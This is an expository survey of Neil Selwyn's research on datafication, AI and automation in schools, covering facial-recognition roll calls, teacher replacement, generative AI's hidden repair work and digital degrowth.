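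In *our headline finding in 240 characters* (2021), the Data Smart Schools team wrote that real-time feedback, individual nudges and self-regulated learning remained incompatible with the bureaucratic and professional habits of mass schooling. So far, they said, "we have 'schoolified' data rather than 'datafied' schools". Staff mostly worked with small, improvised spreadsheets. The team offered this as an interim summary and hoped to improve on it, but it qualifies Selwyn's 2015 claim that schools increasingly functioned along "data driven" lines.

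The finding is not entirely reassuring for critics of datafication either. Data Smart Schools' *Why we need to talk more about data (in education)* (2020) points out that profiles, dashboards and automated nudges come into classrooms inside the products teachers and students use, whether or not the school wants them. The team responded by working with schools on "doing data differently", which first requires people to notice that they are already working with data.

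Pangrazio and Selwyn (2023), in *Critical Data Literacies*, extended this from schools to everyday life. They rejected the idea that datafication is inevitable. They started from critical literacy, a tradition of teaching people to ask whose interests a text serves, and applied it to privacy, algorithmic bias, disinformation and data justice, which concerns whether the use of data is fair to different groups. Understanding is a limited remedy, because a student may know exactly how the attendance system works and still be unable to opt out. This may be why they called for people to rethink the role of data collectively.

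### Podcasts

Selwyn was hosting the podcast *Meet the Education Researcher* when two students, Bolea and Saleheen, interviewed him. He told them that technology companies and enthusiasts dominated discussion of ed-tech, and that teachers had to speak up for themselves because nobody else would. Few teachers have time to read a 200-page ethnography, so his podcasts are a more practical way to reach them.

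Another podcast, *Education Technology Society*, covers subjects that come up in most staffrooms, including phone bans, screen time and AI. Selwyn has talked to Kate Mannell about why "screen time" is an unhelpful idea, to Emanuele Bardone about Estonia's plan to bring AI into schools, and to Mark Carrigan about AI and the loss of trust in universities. Sonja Hartio, of the University of Helsinki, described her research on what students think about having smartphones at school. Selwyn had asked for teachers to be brought into the argument, but these guests are all university researchers, so the programme mainly brings research to teachers.

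## Artificial intelligence and automation in schools, 2019 to 2026

### Could and should

Most of the software in Selwyn's earlier research stored or carried information and left decisions to teachers. From about 2018 he wrote more about software that makes some of those decisions. *Six reasons AI technology will never take over from human teachers* (Selwyn, 2018) began with what he thought a machine could not do. Teachers once had to learn what they know, so they remember what it is like not to understand it. They can sense what a student is thinking, win a class's cooperation, think aloud, hold attention with their voices and bodies, and improvise. He worried that teachers rarely put these skills into words and might lose the argument with the tech industry before they realized it was happening.

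Selwyn's book *Should Robots Replace Teachers?* followed in 2019, with a title proposed by the publisher. In an EdSurge interview also called *Should Robots Replace Teachers?* (Young, 2021), Selwyn said he had thought the title "dreadful" and spent months trying to write a disclaimer, but came round to it because of the word "should". Robots could replace teachers, he said, but whether they should depends on what people want from education. This is why Selwyn (2019) insists that adopting a technology must be presented as a choice. In his review, *We ignore the human factor at our peril*, Andy Hedgecock noted that Selwyn deliberately leaves the title question unanswered.

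Selwyn feared that a teacher's replacement might be worse than the teacher. The "never" of 2018 and the "could" of 2021 are compatible only if that is possible.

Selwyn objected to some classroom machines more than others. He mocked Saya, a Japanese robot that barked orders at students while a hidden person typed its lines, and said a puppet would have done as well. He had a better opinion of small robots that students look after or teach, which he thought worked well with younger children and often with autistic students. He also accepted that automation could spare teachers work they did not want, but he was much more wary of letting it decide what a student should learn next. Summit Learning in the United States and Century in Europe already made such recommendations based on what the student did online, whereas a teacher would draw on much more information.

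In the book, Selwyn calls for "distinctly non-human" kinds of AI instead of imitation teachers. Longman (2019), in *Should Robots Replace Teachers?, by Neil Selwyn*, thought this idea was important but could not tell what such AI would look like. He also found that Selwyn said little about how these products get into classrooms.

### Software that decides

In 2020, Selwyn told Jandrić that the main logic of AI in education was automated decision-making, the use of software to make or steer decisions about people with little or no human involvement. Companies mostly sell this software as a way to inform teachers and nudge them towards better decisions. Selwyn expected that in institutions that already manage their staff closely, it would end up giving people instructions.

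A program might recommend that a girl repeat a unit on fractions. Her teacher knows that she was ill on the day of the test and overrules the recommendation. But if the head teacher starts to check how often staff follow the recommendations, the school turns the same program's advice into instructions, and the teacher has a reason to comply even when she knows better.

Selwyn wanted students and teachers to investigate such systems together. They might work out how their school's learning platform profiles a student, or how an automated marker arrives at a grade, and then adjust the settings to suit the school's values. This assumes that the supplier lets a school inspect and change the product, and that somebody can explain how the system reached its answer. Selwyn and Carlo Perrotta had doubts about the second assumption in *Deep learning goes to school* (2020), a paper on data scientists'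 attempts to predict students' performance on online platforms such as Khan Academy. They criticised the flawed data, the narrow idea of learning built into the platforms, and methods that were partly incomprehensible.

### The school roll call

Many automated decisions in schools are much smaller than these, and Selwyn's favourite example is the attendance register. In early 2019, LoopLearn, a Melbourne start-up, was trying to sell schools a facial recognition system that would mark students present. It said the system would save teachers up to 2.5 hours a week. According to Biometric Update's *Victoria enacts rules for deploying facial recognition in public schools*, the company had a federal grant of A$500,000, which the state's education minister criticised. His department then required government schools to carry out a privacy assessment and get approval from parents, students and the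 department itself. Planned trials in government schools did not go ahead, while trials in private schools continued. LoopLearn's co-founder Zoe Milne said that the company deleted images after matching them, and that she had yet to find a parent who was still uncomfortable once the company had explained the safeguards.

The University of Queensland's *Face recognition technology in classrooms is here* makes a reasonable case for using the technology to take the roll. Schools have to take it, and highly skilled teachers spend time on this menial task while students wait. Selwyn asked Jandrić since when the roll call had been a problem that schools could not solve. He also objected to bringing "cop tech", with its record of discrimination, into classrooms to solve it.

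He examined the business more closely in *Less work for teacher?* (Selwyn, 2022), a book chapter written with Mark Andrejevic and Liz Campbell. It draws on patents, marketing and interviews about AutoRoll, his pseudonym for a small Australian company's product. The first version used wall-mounted iPads and a commercial cloud service. After parents, policymakers and the media objected, the company spent heavily on its own devices, which were meant to recognise students without storing pictures of them. The founders said these devices could not be misused. It is unclear how that claim fits with their technical lead's remark that the system sent faces it could not identify to Amazon's cloud service.

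AutoRoll's makers also put the lost time at 2.5 hours a week, or six minutes a lesson for a teacher with 25 lessons. One of the founders estimated that logging in and marking the register took two or three minutes, and that settling a class that had become rowdy in the meantime took another five. On those figures, the class would have to become rowdy in 15 to 20 of the 25 lessons for the teacher to lose 2.5 hours. AutoRoll also wouldn't save all of the two or three minutes, because the teacher would still have to log in and confirm its list.

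The teachers and union officials whom Selwyn interviewed disputed that calling the roll wasted time. They said teachers use it to greet students, settle them and gauge their mood from their answers, and new teachers use it to learn names. A teacher may also wait ten minutes before calling the roll so that a student who is having troubles and is often late is not marked late again. The union officials expected that someone at the school would have to keep rebooting the system. A government privacy official saw no need for it, and only a handful of schools had adopted it.

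These people were likely to be sceptical, and the chapter has no timings of real roll calls to compare with the company's figure. One of the teachers acknowledged that some colleagues just get the roll done and move on. Waiting for the late student is kind, but it makes the record less accurate, which matters if the school relies on it to find missing children. The privacy official's objection is harder to answer, because an ordinary register already serves most of the same purpose without scanning faces.

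To justify such a system, a school would need an attendance problem that its existing register could not solve. A trial would have to show that the system solved that problem, saved staff more time than they spent correcting its errors, and recognised students of different ethnic backgrounds equally well. Families would need a way to refuse. Selwyn would add that teachers and students should help design it. He suggested starting from a different idea of care, in which a teacher takes the time to ask how a child is feeling and the school does more than confirm the child has entered the room. He doubted this would get far unless schools changed.

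A follow-up article, *AutoRoll* (2023), traces how the company adjusted its product and its pitch as it dealt with officials and educators, and how it used the promise of a technical fix to win trust where government oversight was patchy. The technology has spread much further in the Brazilian state of Paraná, where facial recognition has replaced the roll call in more than 1,700 schools since 2023, according to Investigate Europe's *Blocked in Europe, deployed abroad*. The teacher photographs the class with a phone, and the app marks anyone it does not find as absent. The contrast with Victoria supports Selwyn's view that adoption is a choice, although in both places the state had more say than the teachers.

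### What Australians think of facial recognition

The roll-call research was part of a wider project on public responses to facial recognition, which ran from January 2020 to December 2025. Andrejevic, a media scholar at Monash, led the project, and Selwyn was one of the investigators. The two also published a book, *Facial Recognition* (2022).

Their team surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,006 Australian adults in April and May 2024 for the report *Australian public attitudes to facial recognition technology*. Almost three-quarters said they knew little about the technology, and one in twenty felt they knew a lot. According to Biometric Update's *Australians support facial recognition for govt use but not in shops*, 43.5 per cent supported its use overall. Monash University's *New survey finds only a quarter of Australians understand facial recognition technology* and Andrejevic's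 *Australians like facial recognition for ID* (2024) reported that support varied considerably between particular uses.

| Use of facial recognition | Support (%) |
|---|---|
| Identifying people after a disaster or war | 80 |
| Identifying criminal suspects | 75.2 |
| Checking age for online gambling | 61 |
| Access to government services | 57 |
| Checking age for online pornography | 51 |
| Tracking workers' location and productivity | 16 |
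| Tracking and targeting shoppers | 15 |

The two accounts disagree about the first item in a way that matters considerably to anyone answering the question. The university's account describes identifying the bodies of victims, while Andrejevic describes verifying the identities of people who have lost their documents.

Ninety per cent of respondents wanted to know when and where the technology was being used on them, and the chance to consent. Consent is difficult when schools use it to take the register, because children cannot easily leave the classroom to avoid the camera. Most respondents also thought the technology accurate or very accurate, although accuracy varies between systems and has been lower for some demographic groups. Many said they knew little about the subject, so their answers may well change as they learn more. The report recommended better public education, independent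 testing, a national register of uses and a way to report errors.

The Australian Research Council funded the survey through its Discovery scheme for individual projects. It separately funds the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, a national centre led from RMIT University in Melbourne, with research groups, called nodes, at several universities. The Centre studies how automated systems affect people and how to make the systems fairer and more accountable. Selwyn is an Associate Investigator at the Monash node, according to his Centre profile. The Centre republished Andrejevic's article about the survey but did not fund the survey or the roll-call chapter, which credits the Discovery grant and an earlier one from Monash.

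### Generative AI and the work of repair

When Jandrić asked Selwyn in 2020 which kinds of AI might be exciting in a classroom, he named software that generates language and images. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and such software, known as generative AI, soon spread widely in schools. Selwyn was much less excited about how schools were asked to use it. Teachers heard that it would save them time on lesson plans, worksheets and other routine work.

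Selwyn, Ljungqvist and Sonesson, in *When the prompting stops* (2025), interviewed 57 teachers at eight schools in Sweden and Australia about this promise. *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools* (2025), a commentary published on Punya Mishra's blog, explains that the teachers checked and repaired what the software gave them. A history teacher who asks for a worksheet may get one that is too hard for her class, repeats last week's lesson and includes an invented quotation. She needs to know both the history and the class to correct it. The commentary therefore raises the question of whether novice teachers could manage this work.

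All 57 teachers had used generative AI and felt confident about using it in future, so their complaints probably do not come from a general dislike of the technology. But interviews cannot show whether correcting the AI's output took longer than writing a worksheet from scratch, and teachers who complained about the corrections may still have saved time overall.

Selwyn went further in an interview in Barcelona, *Critical studies on education and technology* (Selwyn, Rivera-Vargas and Herrera-Urízar, 2025). He said that AI and other automated systems were creating more invisible work for teachers, some of it in the evenings and at weekends, and were quietly deskilling them. The claim about deskilling is a little hard to reconcile with the study of repair, because repair takes skill. Both could be true if experienced teachers keep their judgement while new ones never get enough practice to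 develop it.

Selwyn wanted teachers to regain the confidence to say "no" to technology that does not help them, but some have less freedom to refuse than others. *Relief or displacement?* (2025), a separate interview study of 22 American teachers, describes an executive order that directs US schools to bring generative AI into all subjects. Teachers there may have little choice about whether to use it, even if they can choose how.

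### A sociology of education and AI

Selwyn's recent visiting posts have given him new collaborators. He is an honorary research fellow at Oxford's Department of Education from 2023 to 2027, according to *Neil Selwyn*. He introduced a special issue of the *British Journal of Sociology of Education* with three Oxford researchers, Shi, Eynon and Knox. Eynon had previously edited *Learning, Media and Technology* with him.

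In *Toward a sociology of education and artificial intelligence*, whose draft cites papers from 2026, Shi, Selwyn and colleagues complain that sociologists of education were slow to study platforms, smartphones and social media, much as Selwyn had earlier complained about computers. They want the discipline to do better with AI, and propose that it study the hype around AI, its injustices, its political economy and its everyday use.

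On hype, they warn critics against repeating a company's claims about its product as grounds for alarm. They suggest studying the effects of these claims, such as attracting investors or making adoption look inevitable. On injustice, they argue that giving everyone equal access to AI is not enough if the systems favour some groups. They also count as injustices the low pay of workers who label data and the water that data centres consume, which a survey of access within one country would miss.

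Their most interesting remarks, on everyday use, explain why people use AI that they know to be flawed. A student may hand in a mediocre essay written by AI because the school requires nothing better. A teacher may generate impersonal feedback because the school expects more feedback than anyone could write. If so, banning the software would leave the cause in place. Selwyn made the same argument in 2003, in a paper about students who ignored computers rather than using them constantly. In both cases, he looks for the explanation in the work that the institution sets.

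### The 2019 argument after ChatGPT

AI has advanced a lot since Selwyn listed his six reasons, and some of them are weaker now. He wrote that computers were largely incapable of improvising. A student can now tell a chatbot that she is confused and get a new explanation, a different example or a simpler question, and she can carry on the conversation aloud. A chatbot can also do much of what he meant by adjusting a talk to its audience. His points about a teacher's physical presence, and about having once been a learner, have held up better. They show that a teacher is different from a machine, but not how much the difference affects what students learn.

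Selwyn still regards talk of AI replacing teachers as unfounded. In a blog post republished by NEPC, an education policy centre in Colorado, he argued that teachers must answer it anyway, because hype can matter even when it is wrong. This puts critics in a difficult position, since he and Shi warn in their paper that answering a company's claims can lend them weight.

His next book, *AI and education: the challenge of thinking differently*, was due from Polity in late 2026. In *Thinking Differently*, a draft passage published by Critical Studies of Education & Technology, he criticises current AI for errors, bias, surveillance and environmental damage, and for reducing education to a "routine, formulaic and utterly mindless" version of itself. But he does not rule AI out, provided people can design it to improve education for everyone without these harms. His objection about errors will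 weaken if models make fewer of them. His objection to a narrow idea of education would remain, because a system that marks every essay correctly may still encourage a school to set only the essays it can mark.

### Digital degrowth and the turn to alternatives

After his election as a fellow in 2024, Selwyn told the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia that critics of digital education were good at finding problems but far less successful at pointing to plausible alternatives. He asked what they wanted if they did not like the technology of Sam Altman and Bill Gates. During his paid secondment to Lund University in Sweden in the first half of 2025, he enjoyed travelling to Copenhagen, Warsaw and Oslo for work without feeling exhausted or "environmentally guilty".

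The environment is central to his own answer. He had told Jandrić in 2020 that ed-tech took abundant electricity, connectivity and cloud storage for granted, and that the climate might not allow this for long. Selwyn (2025) develops this point in *Digital Degrowth*, where he proposes cutting digital technology back to forms that are sustainable, shared and locally controlled. The name comes from the degrowth movement, which wants rich societies to reduce production and consumption in a planned way. Selwyn wants people to use their present devices less, but also to rethink what the devices are for, guided by the degrowth principles of conviviality, autonomy and care. He looks for examples among computer scientists, hackers and environmental activists who are already trying to work this way.

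A school that followed his ideas might repair its old laptops, share them between classes and run a simple lesson-planning system that a nearby university maintains. It might also decide that some lessons need no computer. In the Barcelona interview, he said he had no problem with Google or Microsoft in general, and that many people in tech companies had good values, but he objected to every school using one platform designed in San Francisco. He wanted universities, governments, small local firms, communities and students to help build alternatives.

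The obvious objection is that small local technology cannot replace the large platforms. A large company can spread the cost of security, updates and support over millions of users, while a school's own system may depend on one enthusiast who could change jobs. Transforming Society, in an article sympathetic to community technology, acknowledges that the practices it recommends exist only in a "nascent form". AI makes this harder, because a school can run a small model on its own machines but could not afford to train a leading one.

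Selwyn proposes public money and shared effort, so that local control need not mean each school works alone. A state could maintain common software and let schools adapt it. This is plausible for timetables, registers and lesson materials, but less so for search engines or advanced AI. It would also need careful funding, because schools with rich parents and a nearby university would otherwise build the best local tools, widening the gap that Selwyn has worried about since Cardiff. His school-data project found plenty of small local technology already in use, mostly spreadsheets staff had improvised. These suited the schools that made them, but somebody had to maintain them.
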